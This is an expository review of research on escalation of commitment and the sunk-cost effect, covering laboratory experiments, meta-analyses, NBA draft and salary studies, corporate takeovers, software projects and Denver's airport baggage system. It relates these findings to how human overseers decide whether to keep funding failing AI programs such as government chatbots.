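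The preference effect could also help explain why replications of Staw's experiment have had different results. The two divisions in his experiment had similar histories of decline, so some participants may have picked one without much conviction. If preference is what matters, such a choice would do little to commit them.

Preference probably does not explain the whole responsibility effect. In their second and third experiments, the card-game researchers recorded players' preferences and found that preference and responsibility each made further betting more likely. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and co-authors, which found that preference had too small an effect on escalation to account for the effect of responsibility.

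It is also harder to show that preference causes reinvestment. Researchers can randomly assign who makes the first choice, but in these experiments they only measured preferences. Someone who favours a division may be more optimistic about it, perhaps because they noticed something in the figures that justifies optimism. Preference is therefore not always a bias, although five years of bad results should usually weaken it.

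If the preference effect carries over to AI programs, an organisation cannot tell who is likely to escalate only from who signed the original approval. A new director who campaigned for the program from another department may be as committed to it as the person who approved it, while a board member who voted for it reluctantly may be less committed. These are inferences from students' choices, but an organisation could check them against records of who argued for the program before it began.

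### How people judge the evidence

Besides accounts, overseers can usually read evaluations and ask for advice. Escalation researchers long believed that people responsible for a failure look for information to defend their decision, mainly because of a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks with only 12 people in each condition. Participants responsible for a failure mostly asked for information about the project's past, which Conlon and Parks took as a sign of self-justification. But Schultze and colleagues noticed that the most popular item was described as explaining why past projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to know.

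The researchers repeated the experiment with 176 students and added statements that clearly defended or criticised the original investment. Of the students responsible for a failed investment, 39% chose a statement defending it, compared with 46% of the other students. In the next experiment, 204 students could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which recommended reinvesting. To raise the stakes, the researchers told the students who had made the first choice that their photographs and decisions would appear in a conference presentation. Students read 5.8 reports on average, and those who had made the first choice read a similar mix of reports from the two sides to those who had not.

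The bias appeared in how students judged what they had read. In the third experiment, 164 students chose four reports and rated the credibility, relevance and author expertise of each from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had no investment decision to make. Students who had made the first investment decision shifted their ratings in favour of reinvesting by an average of 0.40 points per report, compared with almost no shift (−0.01) among those who had not made it.

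In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave every student two reports on each side and deliberately made some of them poor. One weak report tied the dollar to the Argentine peso, cited a lack of demand from Mongolia and Tibet, and strongly recommended further investment. Students recognised the bad arguments, rating the good reports more than two points higher than the poor ones. Responsibility biased their ratings by 0.48 points, about a fifth as much.

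This time, though, the students who had made the first choice hardly differed from the neutral raters (+0.17), and those who had not made it leaned towards withdrawal (−0.31). Schultze and colleagues think the neutral raters' slightly higher opinion of the reports against investing may have distorted these figures. Adding 0.22 points to both groups' scores to correct for this gives a pattern like the one in the third experiment. Without the correction, the students who had not made the first choice appear to be the biased ones, so the evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence about which group judged the reports correctly.

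Adjusting for the students' ratings of the reports reduced the estimated effect of responsibility on reinvestment by about a third in Experiment 3 and nearly two fifths in Experiment 4. Students also reinvested more when the reports in favour were well argued and less when the reports against were well argued, so they were not just inventing reasons for a decision they had already made. This does not show that biased ratings caused the extra investment, because students who already wanted to reinvest may have rated the supporting reports more highly.

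If overseers of AI programs behave the same way, making them read a critical evaluation will not remove the bias, because they would probably have read it anyway. They may still dismiss it by deciding that its test cases were unrealistic or that its authors did not understand the service. An organisation could guard against this by asking overseers to agree on what counts as a sound evaluation before they see the results.

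### Money already spent

The responsibility effect is easy to confuse with the sunk-cost effect, which is the influence of earlier spending on a decision. Experiments on responsibility change who made the first choice and keep the earlier spending the same, while experiments on sunk costs change the spending, as Arkes and Blumer did in their story about the plane. Everyone in Staw's study saw a division that had already received $10 million, so the sunk cost alone cannot explain why students who had made the first choice gave it more than the others did.

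The sunk-cost effect has replicated better than Staw's results, at least in hypothetical stories. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three studies that Dilip Soman published in 2001. Soman had found that people give less weight to time they have spent than to money. His subjects were university students in Hong Kong and Colorado who filled in paper questionnaires. Petrov and colleagues gave all three studies, in one online survey, to 821 American adults with an average age of 44.

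One study asked people which project they would work on, and varied whether they had already put money or time into one of the projects. The researchers measured how strongly this earlier investment affected the choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| What people had already spent | Effect in Soman's study | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Time | 0.02 | 0.32 |

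An effect of 0.23 would mean that past spending raised the share of people choosing a project by about 23 percentage points, if they would otherwise have split evenly between the projects. The effect for money was smaller than in Soman's study but still clear. Time already spent also mattered, contrary to his conclusion. In a different story, about theatre and concert tickets, money did have more influence than time, though the difference was smaller than Soman found (0.38 instead of 0.61).

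Soman had also reported that teaching people to treat time like money made them more likely to honour time already spent. This had no effect in the replication, but Petrov and colleagues gave people a short passage to read, whereas Soman had given a class. Their results suggest that both the money spent on an AI program and the months staff have spent adapting to it may influence its overseer, although the survey participants were not overseeing anything.

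Some people also honour sunk costs when real money is involved. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. Keeping it is more clearly a mistake than anything in Staw's task, because nobody could gain by refusing the exchange. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to value things more because they own them. Not every experiment with real consequences finds a sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse when they had to act.

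Sunk costs can also affect people who did not incur them. Białek and colleagues describe research by Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into making it. Białek and colleagues considered whether their own participants might have inherited a commitment too, which would explain why responsibility made no difference. They rejected this explanation because participants gave less to failing divisions than to successful ones. But participants could have given failing divisions less and still given them too much. A new overseer might likewise give a failing AI program too much if they felt bound by what their predecessor had spent.

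### From students to professional overseers

Participants in these experiments usually learned that their first choice had failed only minutes after making it. They had no staff to protect, and no employer would judge them on the result. The experiments therefore test psychological explanations such as self-justification, but leave out most of the career and organisational pressures that could keep a real program going. Even if laboratory studies found no responsibility effect, officials might still hide a failing AI program to protect their reputations.

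Most of the experiments end after a single decision to reinvest, whereas an overseer may receive results every month. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people escalated at first but stopped after repeated bad news. Overseers can also do things the students could not, such as commissioning a small trial or asking the supplier for better figures. They often decide as a group, and members who opposed the program may challenge those who favoured it.

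Experience may also reduce escalation. Barton and colleagues ran their experiment inside a working organisation, using a decision about selling expenses, and found no tendency to invest more after bad results. They suspected this was because their subjects were already familiar with such decisions. Most officials have not yet had to decide whether to close an AI program, so they may lack this advantage.

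Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting with a bad project and abandoning a promising one too soon had different effects on how far managers escalated in a later project. An overseer who once closed a service that a rival then made profitable may therefore respond to a failing AI program differently from one who kept a bad service running, even if both read the same report.

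## Conditions that strengthen or weaken escalation

Escalation experiments often produce different results because they differ in more than who made the first choice. The project may be nearly finished in one scenario and half finished in another, or one study may test students and another managers. Researchers call a condition that strengthens or weakens an effect a moderator. They look for moderators by comparing many studies or by changing one condition within an experiment.

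None of the experiments below involved people overseeing a deployed AI program. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) looked for a sunk-cost effect, but in an AI model's own choices. This section therefore links these conditions to AI programs by analogy, and some of the analogies are closer than others.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the conditions that researchers had linked to escalation, drawing on more than 160 studies. A meta-analysis puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. The table shows the direction of the main relationships.

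| Kind of condition | More escalation | Less escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Uncertainty, improving results, an early preference for the project | Greater risk, information about other uses of the money, gathering more information |
| Psychological | Money and time already spent, expertise, confidence, responsibility for the first choice, threats to the ego, closeness to completion | Anticipated regret, a positive description of the situation |
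| Social | A close-knit group | |
| Structural | Managers whose interests differ from the organisation's | |

Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018) write in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* that threats to a person's ego, meaning their self-image or reputation, were among the strongest predictors of escalation.

Some of these conditions are sound reasons to continue, not biases. Improving results justify more patience, and O'Brien and Folta argued that uncertainty can make it worth waiting before ending a project.

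*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs alone and found a large effect. The effect was larger still in experiments about information-technology (IT) projects, possibly because people cannot see how much of a piece of software remains unfinished, so a project can seem 90% complete for a long time. But the IT experiments may also have differed from the others in their participants or the sums involved. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005), reported that results varied more than chance differences between participants would explain.

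This is the most relevant of the pooled findings because an AI program is also an IT project. But a deployed program produces results that an overseer can inspect, so it may be easier to judge than unfinished software.

A later and larger meta-analysis, *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), pooled 100 samples from 44 studies and found a moderate effect. Sunk costs shifted decisions by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, and by 0.44 when people were deciding whether to continue a project. In those decisions, the effect was weaker among non-students, but familiarity with economics made no reliable difference. Results varied widely between samples. Judging from the published standard error, their standard deviation was about 0.7, larger than the average effect.

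Publication bias could make all of these averages too high. Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that does not, and a meta-analysis can include only the results its authors can find. Suppose that sunk costs really shift decisions by 0.2 standard deviations, and that many researchers each test 50 people with a sunk cost and 50 without. Their estimates will scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and only those above about 0.39 will be statistically significant. Roughly one experiment in six will get such a result. The top sixth of a bell curve averages about 1.49 standard deviations above its centre, so these experiments will report an average effect of

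0.2 + 1.49 × 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

If journals published only these experiments, a meta-analysis would estimate the effect at two and a half times its true size. With 20 people in each group instead of 50, the average published effect would be nearly 0.8. Publication bias could therefore make sunk costs seem more important in IT projects if the IT experiments were smaller than the others. It could also exaggerate the effect of any condition in Sleesman and colleagues' review that researchers had studied mostly in small experiments.

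Real journals are less selective than this. Roth and colleagues also searched for theses and working papers. They describe a published experiment in which most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on reaching each island. They calculated that 148 more results averaging zero would be needed to bring the overall effect down to 0.2. But they did not estimate with this calculation how many unpublished results exist, and some of those could show the opposite effect.

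### Closeness to completion

Arkes and Blumer's story about the plane varied spending and progress together. The airline company that had spent most of its budget had also finished 90% of the plane, so people may have wanted to complete it rather than to justify the money. Ting (2009) raised this objection to the usual account of escalation in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, arguing that high sunk costs normally come with progress towards a goal, and that the progress may be what keeps people going.

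Being close to completion can be a good reason to continue, because it lowers the remaining cost. In the chatbot example, expansion costs $3 million and has a 30% chance of yielding $7 million. If the agency had already spent $2 million of the $3 million, finishing the expansion would be worth

0.3 × $7 million − $1 million = $1.1 million.

The agency should finish, even though it should not have started. Being close to completion causes escalation only if people continue more often than the lower remaining cost justifies.

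*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022) separated the effect of time already spent from the effect of closeness to the goal. It used foraging tasks in which a subject waits through a countdown for a reward and can leave at any time. Subjects became less likely to leave as the reward got closer, but the time they had already waited also made a difference. The countdown showed them exactly how much waiting remained, while the overseer of a software project rarely knows how much work is left.

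*The critical point*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes how managers near the end of a project may also start to care more about completing it than about what it will deliver. It cites a 2011 paper by Jensen and co-authors, who argued that decision-makers hide more bad news as completion approaches. If so, overseers would get the least reliable reports near the end of a project.

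The closest equivalent in an AI program is a rollout that has reached almost every office. An unfinished plane is useless, but a chatbot helps or harms each office that adopts it, even if the rollout is never finished. Adding the last office is usually worth no more than adding the first, unless it lets the agency shut down an older system. An overseer who approves the last stage just to complete the rollout therefore has a weaker case than the airline company did.

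### Continuing as action or inaction

An overseer may keep a program going by approving it or by doing nothing, depending on how the organisation arranges the decision. Feldman and Wong tested whether this difference matters in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (2018). In their scenario, a company has spent $5 million of a $10 million budget on a radar-scrambling device when a rival launches a better one. In one version, the project closes unless the vice-president authorises more money. In the other, the company has already set aside the whole budget, and the project continues unless the vice-president stops it. Participants rated their willingness to continue the project from 0 to 100.

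| Experiment | Participants | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 2 | American adults online | 54 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 3 | American adults online | 50 | 39 | 0.31 |
| 4, first answer | Students in Hong Kong | 54 | 47 | 0.27 |
| 4, after imagining the outcomes | The same students | 54 | 44 | 0.41 |

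People were more willing to continue when continuing required action, with a pooled difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Feldman and Wong suggest that bad news makes people feel they should do something, so they favour whichever option requires action. The pooled figure uses the second answer from the fourth experiment, and would be about 0.33 with the first. The effect may be smaller in other settings, because all four experiments used the same story and the researchers preregistered only a preliminary test.

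This result is compatible with Drummond's account of entrapment, in which projects continue without a decision, because Feldman and Wong asked all their participants to decide. Some participants in the third and fourth experiments read a version that did not say what would happen if they did nothing. Most of them (78% and 65%, respectively) assumed the project would continue.

In an AI program, the equivalent is how staff present a decision to the overseer. When staff propose giving a failing chatbot more users and a newer model, they are asking the overseer to act, and rejecting the proposal can look like doing nothing about the failure. The analogy is fairly close because the participants were also deciding whether to authorise money after bad news, though they had only two options.

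### Anticipated regret

People may also continue a project because they imagine stopping it and then learning that it would have succeeded. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* (Wong and Kwong, 2007) reports four studies in which the prospect of regretting a withdrawal increased escalation, even after accounting for responsibility.

An overseer could also expect to regret continuing. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, describes a 2019 experiment by Sarangee and co-authors in which anticipated regret about continuing reduced escalation, while anticipated regret about stopping increased it. This difference may explain why anticipated regret reduces escalation in Sleesman and colleagues' review but increases it in Wong and Kwong's studies.

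It is now less clear that regret causes escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* failed to reproduce Wong and Kwong's result. In its repeat of Staw's task, however, people did give a failing division more of the $20 million if they had chosen it ($8.4 million) than if they had not ($7.0 million). In Nickel and colleagues' second experiment, managers who expected to regret stopping were more willing to continue (a correlation of 0.42), and those who expected to regret continuing were less willing (−0.28). But the managers reported these feelings alongside their decision, so some may have described feelings that fitted their choice.

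Frequent model releases could make it easier to imagine regretting the decision to stop an AI program. An agency that closes its chatbot in March may see another agency succeed with a newer model in June, but an agency that keeps a poor chatbot may never find out what it would have gained by stopping. This analogy deserves less weight than the one for framing because the effect it is based on failed to replicate.

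### What observers think

Overseers often have to justify their decisions to voters, shareholders or colleagues. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) studied how observers judge people who persist. They did so partly because Sleesman and colleagues had concluded that researchers were neglecting social and structural conditions. They recruited 3,888 American adults for three preregistered experiments and analysed responses from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

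In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated executives who completed the product about 0.4 standard deviations higher for integrity and for benevolence than executives who cut their losses. The difference in perceived ability was only 0.18, which could be due to chance. Participants also thought the executives who persisted had a better sense of humour, so part of the effect may be that participants liked those executives more.

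In the second experiment, each observer received a small bonus in real money and could send any part of it to a person who had supposedly just made the executive's decision. The researchers tripled whatever the observer sent, and the recipient would decide how much to give back. Observers sent an average of 60% of their money to people who had escalated and 47% to people who had not, which Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more money.

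In the third experiment, the participants made the executive's decision themselves. Those who escalated went on to return 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who did not, so the observers' trust had some basis. But people who knew an observer would see their decision were about as likely to escalate as people who decided in private (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). A large effect of being watched is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already absorbed how others would judge them, and so behave the same way when nobody is watching.

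Dorison's results complicate the career explanation for escalation. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, managers continue a project to hide a failure that would make them look less able. Dorison's observers already knew that the project was in trouble, and they saw persistence as a sign of good character. Publishing a program's results would therefore remove the chance to hide failure, but managers might still escalate to show good character.

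The AI equivalent is a program that a politician or executive has publicly promised to deliver. Voters may respect a leader who keeps such a promise, but in the story Dorison and colleagues used in their experiments, the inferior product harmed nobody. People who lost benefits because of a chatbot's wrong answer would probably judge persistence more harshly, though the experiments did not include such a case.

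### Earlier decisions and mistakes

Jackson and colleagues tested whether escalation fades over repeated decisions by giving 110 undergraduates up to five funding decisions about the radar project, with more bad news each time. After the initial investment, an estimated 98% continued at the first request for more money, but only 68% did at the fourth. Students who continued became angrier and less confident, and the less confident students were less likely to continue at the next decision.

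Confidence may matter outside the laboratory too. In an article for the University of Delaware, Sleesman describes a later review of research on entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Mount Everest. In that review, positivity was the only influence that appeared consistently. Between decisions, the overseer of an AI program may get mixed results or a new model, either of which could restore the confidence that the students lost. Escalation might therefore fade more slowly than it did in the experiment.

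Mistakes on one project can also affect decisions about another. In Nickel and colleagues' first experiment, 126 European managers imagined working for a car-parts supplier that had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor. Launching it would cost another €3 million and bring in an estimated €250,000 a year, so the launch would take 12 years to pay for itself. Before deciding, some managers read that they had recommended launching an earlier brake sensor and that it had failed. The rest read that they had advised against launching it and that a competitor had succeeded with a similar product. The second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, which the researchers call a small to moderate effect.

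In the second experiment, 176 American managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They decided whether to continue developing a self-repairing concrete, and the researchers gave them bad news whichever option they chose. They then decided whether to continue developing an adhesive worth an estimated $1.17 million or sell the technology to another company for $1.8 million. Selling was clearly better, but 64% recommended continuing. Managers who had wrongly dropped the concrete were again more willing to continue than those who had wrongly kept it, by 0.7 points. Because the managers' own choices determined which mistake they made, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

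Nickel and colleagues predicted that regret would explain this difference, but it did so only for some managers. For example, wrongly dropping the concrete made managers expect more regret about stopping the adhesive only if they were strongly focused on making gains.

Neither experiment included managers who had made no earlier mistake. The difference could therefore mean that wrongly quitting increases escalation, that wrongly persisting reduces it, or both. There is some separate evidence that wrongly persisting reduces escalation. Nickel and colleagues cite two experiments by Ku in 2008, in which people who regretted an earlier escalation escalated less in a later task. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Bragger and co-authors in which past success delayed people's exit from failing ventures, particularly when feedback was ambiguous.

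For AI programs, the corresponding condition is the overseer's experience with earlier tools. If overseers respond as these managers did, those who once rejected a tool that later succeeded elsewhere would be slower to stop a failing program than those who once kept a useless tool running. Because these managers were making decisions about new technology, they are a closer match to AI overseers than student participants are. But they were deciding whether to launch or keep developing a product, whereas an overseer considering an expansion can also look at how the program has performed with real users.

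## Field data from sport, companies and software projects

In an experiment, researchers can give two people the same failing project and vary only how much has already been invested in it. Outside the laboratory, people choose how much to invest, and they invest more in things they expect to do well. A company that spends heavily on a project and then keeps it for a long time may be influenced by sunk costs, or its original reasons for investing may still be good. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) illustrates the problem with shops that charge different prices for the same product. Customers who paid more may use it more because they hate to waste money, but only people who really wanted the product would have paid the higher price. Even randomizing the prices would not solve this, because customers would still decide whether to buy.

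Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, found that three early field studies had not ruled out explanations other than escalation. One study covered bank lending and changes of management. In another, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. In the third, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought theirs. The supervisors and founders may have been escalating, or they may have had a higher opinion of the employee or business from the start.

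### Basketball players and the draft

Professional basketball provides better data because teams measure every player's performance and decide in each game how much to use him. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team that chooses early passes up more of the available players and usually pays a higher salary. If this larger investment influences teams, players chosen early should get more time on court than later choices who perform equally well.

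Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, tested this with players from the first two rounds of the 1980–1986 drafts. They predicted each player's minutes in a season from his performance in the previous one, his position, his injuries, any trades and his team's record, and then checked whether his place in the draft still made a difference. According to Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, each later place in the draft cost a player 22.8 minutes in his second season. The first player chosen would therefore play

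28 × 22.8 ≈ 638 minutes

more than the 29th, in a league where players rarely exceed 3,000 minutes a season. By the fifth season the difference had fallen to 386 minutes.

A coach who ignored sunk costs could produce the same pattern. Suppose a coach expects an early choice to score 20 points a game and a late choice to score 10, and both average 12 in their first season. If the coach gives the original forecast as much weight as one season's results, the new estimates are

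early choice: (20 + 12) ÷ 2 = 16 points

late choice: (10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11 points.

Playing the early choice more is then sensible. If both players averaged 12 points over four seasons, the estimates would be 13.6 and 11.6, so the gap would have shrunk from 5 points to 2. If the effect fades over several years, that may therefore be only because teams are learning.

Camerer and Weber tested this and other explanations on 229 players from the 1986–1991 drafts. Early choices might play more because weak teams choose first and have poor substitutes, so the analysis included the performance of each player's substitutes. To account for learning, Camerer and Weber first predicted each player's current performance from his past performance and draft position, then used that prediction and his draft position to explain his minutes. The prediction already included any information from the draft about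 a player's measured performance, so any remaining effect of draft position needed another explanation.

| Analysis | Minutes lost per draft place, second season | Minutes lost per draft place, fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Camerer and Weber, similar method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, allowing for expected performance | 14 | 2 |

The stricter analysis reduced the effect by about a third in season two and about four fifths in season five. The remaining effect was statistically significant only in seasons two and three. Its size is uncertain because Leeds and colleagues cite a much larger figure for season three, almost 30 minutes per place, from the version of the study published in 1999.

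The remaining effect may not come from sunk costs either. Camerer and Weber point out that the team that most overrates a player is the one most likely to draft him, and that teams may revise their opinions too slowly. The team will then play him too much until it corrects its opinion. This resembles the preference effect, and something similar could happen with AI, since the agencies that buy a system will tend to be those with the highest hopes for it.

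Leeds and colleagues looked instead for a sudden drop in playing time between the first and second rounds of the 1995–2005 drafts. The last player picked in the first round received a three-year guaranteed contract. The next player, often about as good, typically received two years at a much lower salary, often without a guarantee. If financial commitment mattered, the last first-round pick should have played noticeably more. The researchers found no such advantage, and the few significant differences went the other way. However, they included only players who had played at least 500 minutes in one of their first five seasons, which left out players whom teams had given up on quickly. If teams gave up sooner on cheap players than on expensive ones, this restriction would hide part of the effect.

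Studies of NBA salaries have found that higher pay leads to more playing time. Keefer's *Sunk costs in the NBA* (2021) measures this effect using a jump in the league's salary limit for the 2016–2017 season, which came from new television contracts. The jump raised the pay of players who signed that season by an average of 81.7%, compared with those who had signed a year earlier. The extra pay brought them 1.93 more minutes a game, about as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in performance. A study by Hinton and Sun, described in University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019), found a smaller effect. The news site paNOW reports that players in that study got 42 to 48 seconds more a game than equally good players on less than half their salary.

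Over a full 82-game season, Keefer's estimate is about 158 minutes and Hinton and Sun's is about an hour. Keefer's design is more convincing because the television money raised salaries for reasons unrelated to any player's ability, whereas ordinary salary differences may reflect qualities that the statistics miss. But teams still chose whom to sign at the new salaries, so the design does not fully remove the selection problem.

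### Companies that paid more by chance

Guenzel avoided much of the selection problem by studying company takeovers. When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares rather than their value. The deals in the study took an average of 105 days to close, and in that time changes in the stock market could raise or lower the cost of the purchase. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 2 million of its shares at $50 each, or $100 million. The whole market then rises unexpectedly by 10%, and the buyer's shares rise with it. The takeover now costs $110 million, although the buyer has learned nothing new about the business it is buying.

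Guenzel measured this chance change in cost relative to the size of the buyer:

change in cost = unexpected market return × fraction paid in shares × (agreed price ÷ buyer's market value).

In the example, this is 10% × 1 × 0.1 = 1% of the buyer's value. Guenzel calculated this change in cost for 279 American takeovers in which the buyer later sold the whole business, and for similar takeovers in which it had not. The median takeover cost $99 million. Moving from the lower quartile of cost changes to the upper quartile, a difference of 1.28% of the buyer's value, reduced the rate of later sales by 8–9%. Companies that would otherwise sell 50 out of 1,000 such businesses in a year would then sell about 46.

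A rising market might affect later sales of the acquired businesses in other ways, for example by changing business conditions. Guenzel therefore repeated the analysis with market movements just after the deals closed, and with takeovers whose contracts fixed the price in dollars. The movements did not predict later sales in either case. These checks could not show whether paying a higher price had changed the acquired business, but the result changed little when Guenzel allowed for the buyer's performance, debt and financial constraints.

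The same rise in cost reduced sales by 13% while the chief executive who had made the takeover was still in office and by 7% afterwards, which fits the responsibility effect. The effect was no larger among younger executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, which suggests that executives were not mainly protecting their careers. It was about twice as large in the smallest quarter of companies as in the largest (16% compared with 8%). Guenzel takes this as a sign that less sophisticated executives are more prone to the bias, though these comparisons rest on small groups.

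A chance rise in the price does not make a business more worth keeping, so at least some of these companies made a mistake. They may have kept businesses too long after paying more, or sold them too early after paying less. Guenzel favours the first explanation and estimates that higher prices delayed the typical sale by 38 days. During these delays, some of them much longer, the buyers' shares fell an average of 3.9% behind their industry. But poor performance may have prompted the sales, so Guenzel treats this only as suggestive evidence of harm.

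This is the strongest field evidence that sunk costs influence experienced decision-makers. The 8–9% figure comes from comparing companies whose costs differed only slightly, so it does not measure the whole influence of sunk costs, and it concerns keeping a business rather than expanding it. Researchers could run a similar test on AI programs by studying European agencies that owe a supplier a one-off fee in dollars. If the exchange rate moved between signing and payment, some agencies would pay more than others for the same system, and researchers could check whether the ones that paid more were more likely to approve expansions.

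### How often software projects escalate

Software projects have more in common with AI programs than takeovers or basketball players do. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed American information-systems auditors, who check such projects and have less reason than managers to defend them. The researchers counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources even though the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. They estimated from the auditors' answers that 30–40% of projects escalate to some degree.

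That figure includes projects whose decision-makers never received the bad news, perhaps because their staff had concealed it, so it doesn't measure how often overseers wrongly chose to continue. The auditors also judged the projects in hindsight, when they may already have known how a project had ended, and nobody checked their opinions against a forecast made at the time. An auditor may think a project should have been stopped because it was late and over budget, even if finishing it was still worth the remaining cost.

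Keil and colleagues found that escalated projects ended worse than others. They asked one group of auditors to describe an escalated project and another to describe a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought anyone should stop it. Escalated projects would look worse in this comparison even if continuing them had done no harm, because they were already in trouble. To measure any harm from continuing, researchers would need to compare escalated projects with equally troubled ones that were stopped or redirected early.

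The survey is more useful for comparing explanations. The auditors also described how the main decision-maker had behaved, and the researchers tested which descriptions best separated the two groups of projects. Measures of self-justification, sunk costs and conflicting interests all helped to separate them, but closeness to completion worked best, correctly classifying over 70% of each group. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that people are reluctant to abandon something they have nearly finished. However, the auditors may have chosen explanations that made sense of a failure they already knew about.

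A troubled project can still be worth saving. *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes a payment system project at a European bank it calls EuroBank. At first the staff could not agree on what they were building. Managers then treated each problem separately, replacing the project manager and asking for better reports without settling the disagreement. When the forecast cost reached two and a half times the approved budget, the bank's technical experts argued that the difficulties were now under control and that every alternative was riskier. The steering committee's members voted one by one, and all chose to continue.

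The forecast later passed three times the budget, and the head of information technology, under pressure to cut costs, proposed scrapping the project. The incoming chief executive held a hearing and decided to redirect it instead. The bank halted regular work for a month, cut every nonessential feature and reorganised the project. The system worked, and the bank was still using it in 2010. An auditor could reasonably have called the committee's vote escalation, since nobody had addressed the causes of the trouble. But the later decision to continue was different, because it came with a new plan.

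### How Denver abandoned its automated baggage system

In 1992, Denver was building an airport twice the size of Manhattan, and officials realised it would need a fast way to move luggage. BAE Automated Systems agreed to build a computer-controlled baggage system for the whole airport. The system failed in testing, and the city repeatedly postponed the opening. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* cites a newspaper report from August 1994 that the mayor, Wellington Webb, had ordered a low-tech backup. Zulkey recounts that the airport opened in 1995, about a year and a half late and at three times its original budget. The automated system then served only United Airlines, which stopped using it in 2005.

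Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, used the case to divide de-escalation into four phases, in which the people in charge recognise a problem, re-examine what they are doing, look for an alternative and then carry out an exit. Denver's alternative was the backup. Until the city had another way to move bags, giving up on automation would have left it with an airport it could not open. The backup let it open the airport and rely less on the automated system without first deciding whether that system would ever work.

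Ordering the backup also meant spending more on baggage handling after the first system had gone wrong, which could look like escalation. The forward-looking test shows why it need not be. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of delay cost the city $30 million and the backup cost $50 million. The backup would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by more than

$50 million ÷ $30 million ≈ 1.7 months,

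however much the city had already spent on automation. An agency with a failing chatbot might be in a similar position. Paying to restore a telephone service could make it easier to withdraw the chatbot, even though it would raise the total cost of the program.

Montealegre and Keil derived their four phases from this one case, in which the city did change course, so it cannot show that every organisation must go through all four. The case also does not establish whether Denver should have acted sooner, which depends on how likely a repair seemed at each postponement.

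### Whether managers had good reasons to persist

In their review, Berente and co-authors found that people judge information systems by more than their financial return, which supports a more favourable view of decisions like Denver's. Berente told Zulkey that the city wanted a "next-generation airport" and was willing to pay for it, and that escalation is "perfectly rational by some logics". A cost overrun may matter less to someone who wants to modernise a city, for example, or to an engineer who believes the remaining faults can be fixed.

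This is a serious objection to counting escalation by asking auditors. An auditor who judges a project by its budget and schedule may think it should stop, while its sponsors continue it for a benefit the auditor left out. Berente adds that managers often treat people who disagree with them as obstacles, though their objections may be legitimate by another standard. Such a manager may be acting consistently with one standard while ignoring good evidence that the project is failing by others.

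The review explains how people defend projects at different phases, but it does not show that persistence is usually justified, because it did not measure how much the claimed benefits were worth. If managers can justify a project by its financial returns, then by innovation, and then by the difficulty of changing course, they can defend almost any project. Their defence can be sincere and widely accepted even when the expected benefits are smaller than the remaining costs.

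### How the field results compare with the laboratory

Private information and ordinary caution probably explain much of the apparent escalation in field data, but how much varies by study. In basketball, allowing for these factors and for the quality of substitutes removed between a third and four fifths of the original effect, and Leeds and colleagues found no effect at the boundary they tested. The two factors are much less likely to explain Guenzel's result, because the market changed the price after the buyer had committed. The software surveys can't be used to separate them from escalation, because the researchers did not measure each project's prospects.

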